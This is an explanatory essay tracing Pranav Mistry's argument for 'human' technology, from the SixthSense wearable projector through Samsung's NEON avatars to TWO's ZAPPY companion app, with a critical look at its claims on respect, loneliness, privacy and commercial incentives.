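# Pranav Mistry's case for human-like AI agents and digital companions

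## SixthSense and the idea of making computing more human

Pranav Mistry is an Indian computer scientist, inventor and technology executive. He studied design at IIT Bombay, worked for Microsoft in Hyderabad, and then became a doctoral student of Pattie Maes at the MIT Media Lab, according to D'Monte's 2010 newspaper profile, *Tea with BS*. At MIT he built SixthSense, the wearable camera and projector that made him well known in 2009. He joined Samsung in 2012, presented its Galaxy Gear smartwatch a year later, and in 2019 became head of its offshoot STAR Labs, which made the realistic on-screen characters known as NEONs. In 2021 he founded TWO, the start-up behind the AI friend ZAPPY. He has argued throughout his career that technology should become more human, though what he means by "human" has changed considerably.

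Making computing more human can mean making machines that suit people or machines that resemble them. The second meaning involves anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or personality to something that is not human. People do this unprompted when they scold a jammed printer. Designers can encourage it with an avatar, a computer-generated face or body through which a program or person interacts with others. Human-like AI broadly means AI designed to look, speak or behave like a person, whatever its abilities or inner workings. A voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa has a name and a voice, but it is built to carry out spoken commands and answer questions. An AI companion is a conversational AI that its maker offers as a friend, partner or confidant, so its purpose is the conversation itself.

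SixthSense was human only in the sense that it suited people's hands and habits. It had no face, personality or simulated emotion, and nobody could have mistaken it for a companion.

### From mouse rollers to a pendant

*Meet the SixthSense interaction* (Maes and Mistry, 2009) was the first public demonstration of SixthSense, given at the TED conference in February 2009. Mistry gave a fuller account that November at TEDIndia in Mysore. TED's recording of that talk, *The thrilling potential of SixthSense technology* (Mistry, 2009), has been viewed about 19.5 million times.

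In the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, the story starts around 2000 with a computer mouse. Mice then contained a ball that turned two rollers, whose rotation gave the computer the direction of movement. Mistry opened his mouse, borrowed a second one from a friend, and set the four rollers in a line with strings, pulleys and springs. This gave him a motion sensor that cost two dollars and reproduced his physical movements inside the computer.

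Mistry's next experiments included sticky notes whose handwritten messages could arrive as texts or calendar entries, a pen that drew in three dimensions, and a map that took objects in place of typed keywords. A boarding pass laid on the map brought up the flight's gate, and a coffee cup brought up the nearest place to get more coffee. All of these brought parts of the physical world into the computer. In early 2008 he began to consider the reverse, projecting digital information onto the physical world. Before the pendant version, he cut a slot in his bicycle helmet and fitted a projector into it. He then wanted to touch what it projected, so he added a small camera.

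Steve Mann, also at the Media Lab, had already combined cameras and light sources in head-worn and neck-worn devices in the 1990s. One of them tracked fingers using coloured tape, and by 2001 he was using the phrase "sixth sense" for such devices. Mistry's version used cheap parts that anyone could buy, and he was very good at demonstrating it.

### How the device works

*WUW* (Mistry, Maes and Chang, 2009) described the first SixthSense prototype under its earlier name, short for "Wear Ur World". It had a 3M pocket projector and a Logitech webcam mounted on a hat and connected by cable to a laptop in the user's backpack. The parts cost about $350, not counting the laptop. According to Pranav Mistry's project page, *integrating information with the real world*, the pendant version added a mirror to steer the projected light and replaced the laptop with a mobile device in the user's pocket.

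The trick that made this feasible was a set of coloured caps, for example from whiteboard markers, on the user's index fingers and thumbs. Picking out a bare hand against any background was a hard problem for the computer vision of 2009. Finding four patches of known colour in a video frame was fairly easy. Taking a photograph, one of the most popular demonstrations, went like this:

1. The camera films the scene in front of the user and sends the video to the computer.
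2. The software searches the video for the marker colours and tracks the position of each capped fingertip.
3. The user touches each index finger to the opposite thumb, making a rectangle around the view.
4. The software matches that arrangement of coloured points to its "framing" gesture and starts the photo application, which takes a picture of what the user is looking at.
5. Later the user stops at any wall. The projector throws the photos onto it, and the camera goes on tracking the fingers, so that a movement of the hand flicks from one photo to the next.

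Other demonstrations used the same loop. Moving the hands apart enlarged a projected map, drawing a circle on the wrist produced an analogue watch face there, and a keypad on the palm let Mistry dial a phone number. For his paper "laptop", he took the microphone out of a webcam and clipped it to an ordinary sheet of paper. The microphone picked up the sound of a tap, which showed when the finger touched the paper, and the camera showed where.

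Mistry explained to Sharma (2012), in *SixthSense is all about making technology more human*, that when the user holds up a book, the software compares its cover with thousands of covers online and, once it finds a match, can fetch the price and reviews. At TEDIndia he also showed a newspaper with live video playing on the page and a boarding pass that displayed the flight's delay. In the prototype described in the April 2009 paper, objects such as the newspaper carried colour markers or patterns printed in advance, and the software lined these up with markers from the projector so that the image landed in the right place. The paper listed better object tracking as a next step, so Mistry may have removed the printed markers by his talk that November, but in it he mentioned only the markers on his fingers.

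On stage, Mistry called the camera a "digital eye" and spoke of it "understanding" gestures, a mild anthropomorphism common among engineers. He described the underlying software as colour recognition, edge recognition and "so many other small algorithms".

### The argument behind it

Mistry's central claim at TEDIndia was that people are interested in information about the things around them, not in computing. Computers keep that information on rectangular screens, behind a keyboard and a mouse, so people have to turn away from an object and operate a machine to learn about it. Yet everyone already knows many gestures and ways of handling objects without having been taught. No one in India, he said, needs to teach a child the cricket signal for four runs. Computers should therefore accept those gestures and display information on the objects themselves.

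He had made the point more bluntly just before the conference, in Open's *Painting the World with Pixels*: "Technology should learn human behaviour". If his mother wants to send him a message, she should be able to write it with pen and paper and have it reach him, without learning to use a computer. Farmers in rural India should not need English to find out about their crops. He compared the usual way of designing technology to opening the fridge and tossing together whatever is there. He would sooner decide on the meal and then go shopping. He also disliked the online worlds in which some people were leading a "second life", because these draw people away from the physical one. (That complaint sits awkwardly with NEON, whose characters exist only on screens.)

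Mistry closed the talk on the same thought, saying that putting information into everyday objects would help people "stay human" and not end up as "machines sitting in front of other machines". Rediff's *MIT grad Mistry to make digital 'SixthSense' open source* (2009) reports that he told a news agency nearly the same thing at the conference.

The part about learning is more persuasive. Pinching a map or framing a view with the fingers takes almost no instruction, and the "Namaste" gesture, which returned the user to the home screen, was at least a familiar movement. But SixthSense also had a small language of drawn symbols that users had to learn. Drawing a star in the air opened the weather, a magnifying glass opened the map, an "@" opened the mail and an "X" undid the last step. Users also had to wear coloured caps on their fingers.

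The claim about staying in the physical world is shakier. Mistry's examples included watching a speech on a newspaper and playing Pong on the floor of a Boston metro carriage. A passenger absorbed in either has moved the screen to another surface, and is not obviously paying more attention to the train or the people in it. Mistry and colleagues had not tested this when they published. They reported only "very positive" informal feedback over two months and planned a comprehensive user study. The project page's 2010 publication list includes two conference presentations, the original paper and two TED talks, but no such study. The evidence that the interface was intuitive is therefore mostly that Mistry, who invented it, could use it well.

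### "Human again"

Mistry's best-known phrase on the subject comes from Vandana Sharma's interview with him for an Indian electronics magazine, dated February 2012. Asked whether SixthSense would replace phones and laptops, he said no, it would only add an option, and added: "We are going to become human again by making computing more human." The second part of the interview, Electronics For You's *SixthSense is all about making technology more human*, shows that he meant access to digital information without leaving the real world and without necessarily using a conventional device. He also argued that a phone cannot usefully shrink below the size of a readable screen, whereas a projector could shrink to the size of a button and still fill a table or a wall.

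In 2014 a blog reposted a longer text of the interview (Sharma, *SixthSense Is All About Making Technology More Human!*), which includes remarks missing from the magazine's web version. In it, Mistry predicts that the "humanisation of technology" will change how people make and use products. He says wristwatch buyers used to ask whether a watch was accurate, but now take that for granted and ask about brand, colour and design. He adds that large companies hire anthropologists and psychologists to learn how people behave. These remarks are almost certainly Mistry's, though a blog repost is weak evidence on its own. Tinworth (2013), taking notes at a business conference in Barcelona, recorded the same watch example and the maxim "Every industry at its maturity looks for the human touch."

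This argument differs from the one at TEDIndia, though the vocabulary is the same. At TEDIndia, making computing human meant protecting people's attention to the physical world, which is a claim about what is good for them. In the watch example, the argument is that the human touch is what sells once every product works, which doesn't mean it benefits the buyer. The human touch is also a much looser standard, because a talking face on a screen could easily meet it but would do little for someone's contact with the physical world.

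### What became of SixthSense

At TEDIndia, Mistry promised to release the software as open source, "maybe starting next month", so that people could build their own device for about $300. He told the news agency it would take two to three months. In 2010 his project page still listed the building instructions as "coming soon". Two years after the talk, a columnist asked in the Maclean's article *SixthSense promised to be the closest thing to Minority Report technology* whether he had kept his word.

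The SixthSense code appeared at the end of 2011 on Google's hosting service and in early 2012 on GitHub, according to Mexia (2019) in *Why didn't Sixth Sense took off?*, a thread on the project's developer forum. The code was rough. The notes to one copy, SixthSense, describe a program that ran only on Windows and had trouble with 64-bit systems, with documentation still in progress and an Android version "nowhere near complete". In Barcelona, Mistry told the story of a man in Brazil who used the technology to turn his sign language into speech. But by 2019, Mexia observed, the forum was getting as many posts in a year as it had once had in three or four days. Another member, Vasanth Kumar, replied that Mistry had shown a proof of concept, and that the community discovered how complex the device was only when it tried to build one. Few had fully working code, and many who got the software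 running could not connect the hardware properly. These are two hobbyists' recollections, though the state of the code supports their account.

MIT patented the device in *Wearable gestural interface* (Mistry and Maes, 2017), which was filed in February 2010 and granted seven years later. The university's licensing office lists the invention, under the title *WUW*, as non-exclusively licensed. Mistry had told Electronics For You that technology locked up in intellectual property "can be soon forgotten", but SixthSense was forgotten even though its code was opened.

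Some specialists doubted SixthSense from the start. Games Alfresco's *Sixth Sense at TED India* (2009), a post on an augmented reality blog, found the work beautiful but agreed with the researcher Daniel Wagner that it was "conceptual". One obstacle to turning it into a product was the physics of projection. The display specialist Karl Guttag explained the problem on KGOnTech (2023) in a scathing post about a later device, the Humane AI Pin, which clipped to the user's clothes and projected onto the palm. A projector has to compete with the light already falling on a surface, and outdoor daylight is about 100 times brighter than typical indoor lighting. Skin reflects poorly and its creases break up the picture. A projector on a shirt flops about, and the user has to hold a hand up wherever it points. Guttag was judging Humane's laser projector from promotional videos, before the product shipped,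 but daylight and skin would have caused the same problems for SixthSense. In the comments he passed on the observation that the pin was more or less an integrated version of Mistry and Maes's project. Humane released it in April 2024 at $699 and later cut the price to $499. VR & AR Wiki's *Humane AI Pin* now lists it as discontinued.

Mistry himself had moved on long before. His first product at Samsung was the Galaxy Gear, a watch with a small rectangular screen. Tinworth noted that in Barcelona he recommended it with the old example of taking a photograph, saying it took 2.5 seconds to go from wanting the picture to having it, much quicker than with a phone.

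## NEON and the argument for artificial humans

After working on machines that suit people, Mistry began making ones that resemble them with NEON. A NEON is a realistic avatar. STAR Labs called it an "artificial human" and presented it as an individual with its own name, occupation and personality. The company told designboom (2020) that the name NEON combines "neo" and "human". Mistry had announced his appointment at STAR Labs only in late October 2019, according to Free Press Journal's *Pranav Mistry appointed as President and CEO of STAR Labs*. He said in an interview on MacSurfer (2020) that nobody else at Samsung knew what STAR Labs was going to show.

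Mistry showed NEON in January 2020 at CES, the annual consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, after about four months' work. Weeks of teasers had led some people to expect a machine they could mistake for a person.

### How a NEON worked

The demonstrations ran on software called Core R3, for "reality, realtime, responsive", which generated the face, the body and their movements. According to Tom's Guide's *Neon* (2020), the project began with face maps that Mistry extracted from existing videos. These maps record the position and movement of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth. The team then built a digital copy of one engineer that other people could "talk" through, with their expressions moving his face. Engadget's *Neon's 'artificial human' avatars could not live up to the CES hype* (2020) pointed out that deepfakes work in much the same way.

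Next, the team set out to animate a digital face without a person acting out its expressions. They trained neural networks on footage of real people until the software could generate expressions and mouth movements. Some of these were expressions that the real person had never made, according to Digital Trends' *I met Samsung's artificial humans, and they showed me the future* (2020). When an operator told a NEON to smile, Core R3 computed a new smile each time instead of replaying a stored clip. There were supposedly millions of possible variations, though Engadget's reporter saw two.

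STAR Labs gave the response time as 20 milliseconds. That is the length of one video frame at 50 frames a second, so the figure is believable as the time Core R3 needed to draw its next image. TechRadar's *Samsung's Neon avatars are designed to be AI companions* (2020) took it as the time a NEON should need to answer any question, a far bigger claim that nothing at the show came close to meeting.

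Core R3 could not hold a conversation, and the voices came from other companies' services. A NEON could use cameras and other sensors to react to the person in front of it, but it retained nothing after the encounter. In KVIA's *Neon's 'artificial human' is a scary glimpse of the future*, a CNN Business report, Mistry says that NEON "doesn't have any intelligence per se". The team planned to work on a second system, Spectra, over the following year, which was to provide memory, learning and emotion.

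### What visitors actually saw

The live demonstration was limited. Mistry and a colleague pressed buttons and moved sliders on a tablet to make a NEON laugh or raise its eyebrows. Android Authority's *The Neon 'artificial human' presentation at CES 2020 was a trainwreck* (2020) reported a delay of a few seconds before it responded. Gizmodo Australia (2020) described three NEONs performing on command: Karen, an airline worker; Cathy, a yoga instructor; and Maya, a student. A fourth spoke English, Chinese and Korean in a robotic voice and then stopped responding properly, and Mistry apologised to the crowd. The operator could control only one NEON at a time, while the others stayed in an "auto" mode, in which they stretched or leafed through a book.

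Visitors could also ask one NEON questions, with poor results. When someone asked for her favourite gadget at CES, she answered "Las Vegas". Engadget rated the conversation no better than an online chatbot's. The demo required a PC with two 128-core processors.

The footage on the large screens around the booth, in which life-size figures smiled, nodded and handled objects, had impressed people most. Reporters disagreed about what it was. Digital Trends believed that the figures were moving on their own. Engadget concluded that the early promotional videos were videos of humans, and noticed small disclaimers on the booth's screens saying that these were visions of future NEONs. Mistry told MacSurfer's interviewer that a computer had generated all the booth footage, but in advance. TechRadar's reporter saw the same shaven-headed woman on two neighbouring screens. Her face and mouth moved clumsily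 in the live demonstration, but she moved fluently on the other screen, which showed a preset routine. So even by Mistry's account, the convincing footage did not show what Core R3 could do in real time.

### Why a machine should get tired

The demonstration was a poor advertisement for an argument that deserves a hearing on its own. Put together from Mistry's talk and interviews that week, it runs roughly like this:

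1. People talk to voice assistants in commands. Mistry's example was his three-year-old daughter, who shouts at Alexa. As he put it in Cool Hunting's *On NEON's Ambitions for an Artificial Human* (2020), she says "Stop! Open! Close!" and so talks to the machine "in the terms of a machine".
2. The habit changes the people who have it. "We are becoming more like machines rather than machines becoming more like humans," he told the audience at CES.
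3. A voice does not solve the problem. Alexa has one, and people bark at it anyway.
4. People speak considerately to those they respect, and they will respect a machine only if they can think of it as a friend.
5. The machine therefore needs some of what a friend has: a face, moods, and limits to what it knows and how long it will put up with you.

The first step in Mistry's argument continues his 2009 complaint that people have to adapt to computers. SixthSense addressed this by using familiar gestures, while NEON was supposed to become something people would talk to politely.

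This is why he was particular about words. He told MacSurfer's interviewer that if you call something a "digital avatar" or an "AI assistant", "you're calling them a machine already", and you are no longer thinking of a friend. He applied the same reasoning to the design. A human can't work 24 hours a day and answer every question, so he thought a NEON shouldn't either. It would sometimes "get tired" and need time to itself, and the user would think, "Okay, let me only engage in certain discussions. This is my friend." According to Cool Hunting, a NEON could become "upset" at a user who treated it angrily or unjustly.

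The limits on knowledge served the same purpose. People treat Siri and Alexa as tools for looking things up. A NEON would have only the knowledge that suited its role, such as flight attendant or student. If the user asked for some other fact, it would offer to Google it. It would not report the weather or control the lights. There was also an engineering reason for the limits, since storing knowledge locally avoided the delay of querying the cloud.

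The second step of the argument is the weakest. A three-year-old who shouts "Stop!" at a loudspeaker may have learned what it responds to. Mistry gave no evidence that she or anyone else then became curter with people, and without that effect there is little harm for NEON to repair.

The third step is more convincing but awkward for Mistry. He said at CES that neither speech nor a human interface would make a machine human, yet NEON then consisted of a human interface with borrowed speech. He would presumably have pointed to Spectra, so his argument depended on a part of NEON that did not exist yet.

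A long evening does not deplete anything in a NEON's software, and Mistry described its tiredness by what it would "make you feel". People let a tired friend go to bed because the friend would otherwise suffer, whereas a NEON's owner would be deferring to a setting. That might still be good practice in manners, as children learn from playing with dolls, but it is different from respect. The feature also works best on people who forget that somebody chose the setting.

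STAR Labs did not stick to the idea that NEONs would get tired. Someone on the team told designboom that he had no patience for teaching his children mathematics, whereas a NEON would have "unlimited patience". Parents would probably want that, as would a hotel buying a concierge. A NEON that gets tired seems unlikely to attract buyers, except perhaps people who want a companion.

### Company for the old and lonely

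Mistry kept returning to companionship as a use for NEON. He told Engadget's reporter about an old person who "doesn't want facts read out" and would prefer a conversation, a "Dear Diary". The comparison is odd for a being with a face and moods, because people confide in diaries that have neither. Acharya (2020), in *Gujarat-Born Samsung Executive Built The World's First Human Interface For Machines*, summarises an interview from later that month in which Mistry said that technology lacks a face and proposed NEON as company for people who are old or lonely. Angie Chiang, a neuroscientist who worked as a writer at STAR Labs, had volunteered in convalescent homes and imagined NEONs sitting with patients there.

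Mistry gave a similar account to *The Economic Times*, an Indian newspaper. *Samsung's NEON won't take your job but could combat your loneliness* (Matei, 2020) reports that he said many people are lonely despite all the progress in technology, and that assistants can answer their questions but cannot show emotion. He also called NEONs front-end human interfaces to machines. That is a fair description of what STAR Labs had built, and it is also close to the ordinary meaning of "avatar", the word he had rejected at CES.

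Mistry argued that people could feel close to a NEON because they already feel close to fictional characters. He told Digital Trends that he had loved such characters as a child, and that it had made no difference to the connection that they were not real. He told *The Economic Times* much the same about cartoon characters. He is right that people can feel affection for someone who does not exist. But unlike a cartoon character, a finished NEON would answer back, remember what a child said yesterday and belong to a company that charges by the month. His examples show that people could become attached to a NEON, but not whether the attachment would do a lonely person any good.

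The company seemed relaxed about users becoming strongly attached to a NEON. When designboom asked what would happen if someone fell in love with one, the team said, "it's possible! but it's not something we're afraid of." The company also promised never to hide that a NEON was virtual, and never to destroy or alter one, so Maya would always look as she did then. The second promise matters a lot to anyone who has made friends with Maya, but it was a bold one for a project that was four months old and had no business model.

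### Objections and replies

Most of the press first complained that the demonstration fell short of the language used to promote it. Dezeen's *Samsung's artificial Neon humans are "a new kind of life"* quotes Mistry's statement in the press release that "Neon is like a new kind of life." He added that the planet had millions of species and that STAR Labs hoped "to add one more". Gizmodo Australia called the project interesting but, for now, "quackery". The Verge's *Ces 2020 news announcements products tech gadgets* (2020) lists NEON as the staff's choice for the most overhyped thing at the show. Android Authority's reporter was especially annoyed that Mistry told the audience NEON was "not a product" and that not everything had to be about profit, then soon afterwards showed a slide about virtual tellers for banks.

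Mistry replied that NEON was "just a baby right now" and asked people to come back in a year. Chiang recalled that people had laughed at electric cars until Tesla. This is a reasonable defence of a rough demonstration, and several reporters accepted it, but it does not justify calling the software a species when it forgot visitors as soon as they walked away. Thomas Husson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CNN Business that the rhetoric was "quite extreme" at a time when AI was already causing confusion and anxiety, though he thought avatars able to express emotion could help humanise technology.

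STAR Labs said that its technology was completely different from deepfakes, could not manipulate existing media and would not copy people. Future NEONs would have invented faces. "We're not making replicates of people," Chiang told TechRadar. This is clear enough as a statement of policy but doubtful as a description of the technology, because the project had begun by replicating an engineer, and the NEONs at CES had the likenesses of real people. When MacSurfer's interviewer asked how much video it took to capture someone's likeness, Mistry said "nothing much".

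When asked about jobs, Mistry said that NEONs would fill gaps, such as by serving as a backup news anchor when a story broke in the middle of the night. Chiang said that technology had always advanced and that NEONs would augment people. Yet the company told designboom that NEONs could work as hotel concierges, at airline gates and in sales, which are jobs that people do in the daytime. Nothing in the design limited a NEON to hours when no human was available, and a business that had paid for one would have good reason to use it during the day too.

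Mistry was most specific about privacy. He promised an architecture in which nobody, "including me, as a CEO of this company", could see what passed between a user and a NEON. The team told designboom that a NEON's memory would stay local and that it would forget a secret on request. If STAR Labs had built this, it would have compared well with Amazon and Apple, whose contractors had listened to voice assistant recordings the year before. But the memory it was meant to protect was part of Spectra and did not exist. Mistry also expected commercial NEONs to run in the cloud, because drawing them took so much computing power. A company can store memories on a local device while drawing the face on a server, but the user's words and expressions must reach the server in some form for the face to react to them. Mistry did not explain how he would keep that information private.

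Mistry was vaguest about deliberate misuse. When MacSurfer's interviewer raised political misinformation and non-consensual pornography, he compared NEON to nuclear technology, which generates electricity and also makes bombs, and said, "Every technology has pros and cons". The comparison does little to help his case, since governments license nuclear plants, inspect them and control who may buy the fuel. Asked whether STAR Labs would at least limit its customers, he said it would "more than limit" them by encoding restrictions "in hardware". The interviewer could not establish what the restrictions were or how they would be encoded, and it is difficult to guess, because NEON was software that Mistry expected to run on cloud servers.

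Mistry said little more about regulation. According to Acharya's summary, he stressed that there would be rules to guide how people develop and use AI, but Acharya does not say what the rules would be or who would write them. Mistry also spoke to CNN Business of a responsibility to prevent misuse "from the architecture level, from the design level". Together, these remarks leave the safeguards to the designer's good intentions.

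### From companion to bank teller

STAR Labs had promised a beta version by the end of 2020, along with a first look at Spectra, at an event called NEONWORLD 2020. Ordinary users got no beta that year. In November Mistry tweeted that he was already using NEON on his phone and that others would see it before Christmas. He soon took this back, according to Android Authority's *Samsung's Neon 'artificial human' isn't coming to phones anytime soon* (2020). In a December 13 tweet reproduced by Gizmochina (2020), he said NEON would be available in 2021 and "as of now only for B2B", that is, to businesses.

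Businesses came first. In November 2020, Shinhan Bank in South Korea signed an agreement with Samsung to use NEON for customer service and financial advice (Cho, *'Artificial Human Neon' Handles Customer Service*). In December the bank showed a NEON Frame at the opening of its innovation centre. *Samsung shows how NEON artificial humans fit into banking of the future* (Shaik, 2020) describes the Frame as a tall screen with a camera, microphones and a fingerprint reader, to which a bank could add a card reader. At CES in January 2021, STAR Labs launched two services, NEON WorkForce and NEON Content Creation. Besides the Frame, they included View, which put a NEON into a company's phone app, and Studio, which made a NEON perform any script. Inverse's *Samsung Neon wants fake humans everywhere, from your work to the bank* (2021) warned that the services could decimate customer service jobs,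 in a year when tens of millions of Americans had already lost theirs. The name "WorkForce" was tactless given Mistry's earlier assurances about the night-time news anchor.

Spectra probably never reached the public in the form he had described. Shaik lists it among the technologies behind NEON at the end of 2020 but mentions no memory or learning, and Inverse's account of the 2021 products credits only Core R3. None of those products was a companion, and none was the NEON that Mistry had told CNN Business would remember "that you like pizza."

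Mistry left Samsung in June 2021, about a year and a half after the unveiling. Kim reports in *'Samsung's Youngest Executive' Indian Scientist Leaves Samsung Electronics* that the company had made him an executive vice president the year before. Mistry wrote on his website that he wanted to "start something new".

Shinhan remained interested in artificial tellers but turned to other suppliers. Lee (2022), in *Shinhan Bank Participates in CES 2022*, reports that the bank demonstrated an "AI banker" at the show with MindsLab, a Korean avatar company. FinTech Futures' *DeepBrain AI Launches Intelligent Generative AI Bank Tellers at Shinhan Bank* reports that its later tellers came from DeepBrain AI, which made them by filming five bank employees. The tellers handle 64 kinds of request, including deposits and loan applications.

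## ZAPPY and the AI friend as a product

TWO, also known as Two Platforms or TWO AI, started in July 2021, the month after Mistry left Samsung. It is based in Silicon Valley and has branches in Korea and India. At TWO, Mistry returned to the idea of an artificial friend for ordinary people, which STAR Labs had dropped from NEON.

### Artificial reality

TWO originally planned much more than a chat app. In February 2022 Jio Platforms, the digital arm of the Indian conglomerate Reliance, bought a quarter of TWO for $15 million, valuing the seven-month-old company at $60 million. Jio Platforms' press release, *Jio announces investment of US$ 15 million in Two Platforms Inc* (2022), describes TWO as an "Artificial Reality" company whose platform offered real-time voice and video calls with AI, digital humans, immersive spaces and "lifelike gaming". A digital human is roughly what STAR Labs had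 called an artificial human. TWO reasoned that AI had already moved from text to voice and would next become visual and interactive.

TWO planned to start with consumer apps, then move into entertainment and gaming before selling to businesses in fields such as retail, education and health. NEON had gone to businesses first and never reached consumers. The trade site Voicebot's *Indian Telecom Jio Spends $15M* says that by the time of the Jio deal, NEON seemed to have faded away or become purely a business product, citing its "evaporating" website and social media presence.

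Much of the announcement used terms popular in early 2022. Akash Ambani, a director of Jio, praised the team's experience in "metaverse and Web 3.0". The video calls were a more definite goal, but a hard one. NEON had managed only the face at CES, but on a call a digital human also has to recognise what the caller says, work out a reply and speak it, with its face moving to match, before the pause becomes awkward.

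### An AI friend for Korea

ZAPPY, which TWO called an "AI social app", was TWO's first product for the Korean market and was released by the end of 2023. Its AI characters take voice calls, sometimes write to the user first, and remember earlier conversations, which NEON could not do. Apps of this kind usually provide memory by storing old messages, or summaries of them, and passing the relevant ones to the language model with each new message.

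An earlier ZAPPY may also have connected people with each other. *Zappy*, an entry in SourceForge's software directory, describes an app in which users could message both human and AI friends, make video calls with an AI-altered appearance, and have "Magic Chat" write replies in their own tone. The entry is weak evidence, since it names a different developer and reads like automatically generated text. If it is accurate, Magic Chat would have been an odd feature for Mistry, who wants to make technology more human, because users' friends would have been reading a machine's imitation of the user.

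TWO's own figures suggest that many Koreans were curious about ZAPPY. TWO Platforms (2024) announced in March 2024 that ZAPPY had attracted over 300,000 subscribers and tens of millions of AI messages within three months of its official launch. Two months later, 박 (2024) put the number of subscribers at over 400,000 in *Huge Opportunities in AI Models for Non-English Speakers*, an interview with Mistry. "Subscribers" probably means people who had signed up, and TWO did not say how many of them paid or came back. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the average was about 100 messages per account, or roughly one a day. That is little contact for a product meant to be a friend, though some people must have chatted far more and many others hardly at all.

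Running costs matter a lot for a companion because people send it small talk all day and every reply takes computing power. Language models process text in small chunks called tokens, and those trained mainly on English tend to split other languages into many more tokens. Mistry said that his company's SUTRA models, released in March 2024, needed only 10 tokens for a sentence that took ChatGPT 50. Using fewer tokens makes real-time conversation in Korean faster and cheaper. When it released SUTRA, after ZAPPY's launch, TWO said it planned to use the models to improve the app.

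### "A friend-like presence"

In a June 2025 interview for Asia Economy's *Targeting 81% of the World... TwoPlatform's Multilingual AI 'SUTRA'*, Mistry described ZAPPY as "a friend-like presence that initiates conversations and sometimes responds in unpredictable ways." He said it was more than a helper that answers questions about the weather or music.

Mistry drew the same contrast with an assistant that reports the weather when he made his case for NEON, but his idea of a friend has changed. In 2020 the friend had limits that the user was supposed to respect, whereas the 2025 version writes first and sometimes surprises the user. This is livelier than waiting for a command, but it requires nothing of the user. Unpredictability is also easy to produce, since language models normally pick their words partly at random.

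ZAPPY's practice of messaging the user first is a more important change. Much of the pleasure of getting an unexpected message from a human friend is knowing that the friend was thinking of you. A message from ZAPPY may read the same, but it is also a notification that brings a customer back to an app. Mistry did not explain to Asia Economy what prompts these messages, so it is hard to know how much they depend on what is happening in the user's life and how much on the company's wish for people to use the app.

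The newspaper describes ZAPPY as a conversational partner "with emotions and memory". It has memory in the sense that the software can retrieve what a user said last week. The only evidence of emotions is that the character can write as if it had them, which is equally true of a character in a novel.

Mistry also said that "True interaction should include voice, facial expressions, and gestures". He suggested that digital avatars could greet customers in hospitals or banks, and that AI could become a teacher for children. The gestures he has in mind seem mainly to be those an avatar makes to the user, whereas SixthSense was based on the user's own gestures, which the computer had to learn.

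The jobs are familiar from NEON, and they don't obviously need anything like ZAPPY. A bank greeter sees most customers for a few minutes and doesn't need to be their friend. A teacher does need to know the pupil, so memory would help, but a child is less able than an adult to judge what kind of thing is teaching them. The interview contains no evidence that a face or gestures would improve either service.

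By then, companions were only one part of TWO's business, and perhaps a small one. In early 2025 Mistry told the Indian business site Inc42 that he wanted TWO to be the Palantir of the East, referring to the American company that sells data analysis software to governments and large firms. Inc42's *Can TWO AI Become The GPT Of The East?* credits TWO with about 20 paying customers, a voice model and an avatar model, and does not mention ZAPPY. Mistry said chat made up just 5% of large companies' uses of AI. He also said he did not want to raise more capital, but by June he was seeking $40 million to $50 million.

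### What the app sells

The June 2026 listing for Numeric Machines' *ZAPPY* in the American App Store advertises "AI companions that truly understand you". Users can choose a character from a library or create one by defining its personality, backstory and style. Each character has its own voice, and a call is supposed to be like ringing a friend "who's always there for you". The listing describes text and voice chat but no video calls or animated faces, so the app still lacks two of the three things Mistry said true interaction should include.

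"Truly understand" is a strong claim, and the listing includes no evidence for it. A character that remembers a user's exam and asks how it went does something useful and perhaps comforting, but it could do so without understanding what the exam meant to the user.

Custom characters also undercut Mistry's earlier argument about respect, since a ZAPPY user can create a friend who never disagrees. People may well enjoy such a friend, and some will use one to write stories or practise a difficult conversation, but it is poor training in consideration for others.

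The listing shows Numeric Machines as the developer and Mistryland CA Inc. as the seller. Both names also appear on the store pages of *ChatSUTRA*, an assistant described there as "an innovative product of TWO AI", and *Geniya*, a search app that runs on "TWO's Generative Intelligence Engine". Both companies therefore distribute TWO's products. The pages do not show who owns either company, though the seller's name contains Mistry's surname.

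ZAPPY is free to download. ZAPPY Pro costs $4.99 a month or $49.99 a year and includes unlimited character creation. Users can also buy "points" in packs from $0.99 to $29.99. The app is rated 13+ in the United States. In January 2026, the Korean store listed Numeric Machines' ZAPPY with a 12+ rating, a price of 6,600 won a month, and English as its only language. The English-only listing is surprising because TWO had made the app for Korea, and the company's main selling point is serving people who don't speak English. The characters may still be able to chat in Korean, since the store's language field usually refers to menus and buttons.

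### When a friend has a price

ZAPPY makes money from companionship, although Mistry said at CES that not everything had to be about profit. According to its privacy label, the developer may collect contact details, usage data and "user content" and link them to the user's identity. The label does not show that anyone reads the conversations, and an app with a memory has to store some data. But it describes far less privacy than Mistry had promised NEON's users.

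A subscription benefits users because the price is clear and the company doesn't have to sell their attention to advertisers. At a flat fee, each extra message also adds slightly to the company's computing costs, so its ideal customer may be one who pays every month but chats only occasionally, much as gyms profit from members who rarely go. But the company still needs most subscribers to stay. If someone takes up ZAPPY because they are lonely, then makes human friends and cancels, the company loses revenue even though the product has succeeded by Mistry's 2020 standard.

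TWO has two other incentives to encourage heavier use. Points presumably bring in more money from people who use the app more, although the listing does not explain what the points buy. Conversations also give an AI company useful data. 박 reports that TWO was accumulating non-English language data through ZAPPY and Geniya. Mistry told Asia Economy that Korea was highly suitable for data collection because it has a single language, and added that its young people are very open to new things. A Korean teenager who used chats with a ZAPPY character as a diary, as Mistry had once imagined, may therefore also have been supplying TWO with language data.

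Mistry's safeguards for NEON depended largely on the designer's good intentions. The designer now has to weigh those intentions against revenue, though none of this shows that ZAPPY manipulates anyone.

### Zeta and the rules

The Korean app Zeta shows how heavily people can use this kind of product when it succeeds. Its maker, Scatter Lab, lets users create characters and act out stories with them, and many of the popular ones are romantic leads, school bullies or gang bosses. The Star's *AI chatbot that simulates intimacy growing in popularity among South Korean teens*, a 2025 report from The Korea Herald, found that nearly one million users, most of them teenagers, spent an average of two hours and 46 minutes a day on Zeta. Scatter Lab counts 2.3 billion "conversations" a month. If these are single messages, each active user sees about 85 a day. That is far more than ZAPPY's one a day,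 though the comparison is rough because TWO's count of subscribers includes people who tried the app once and left.

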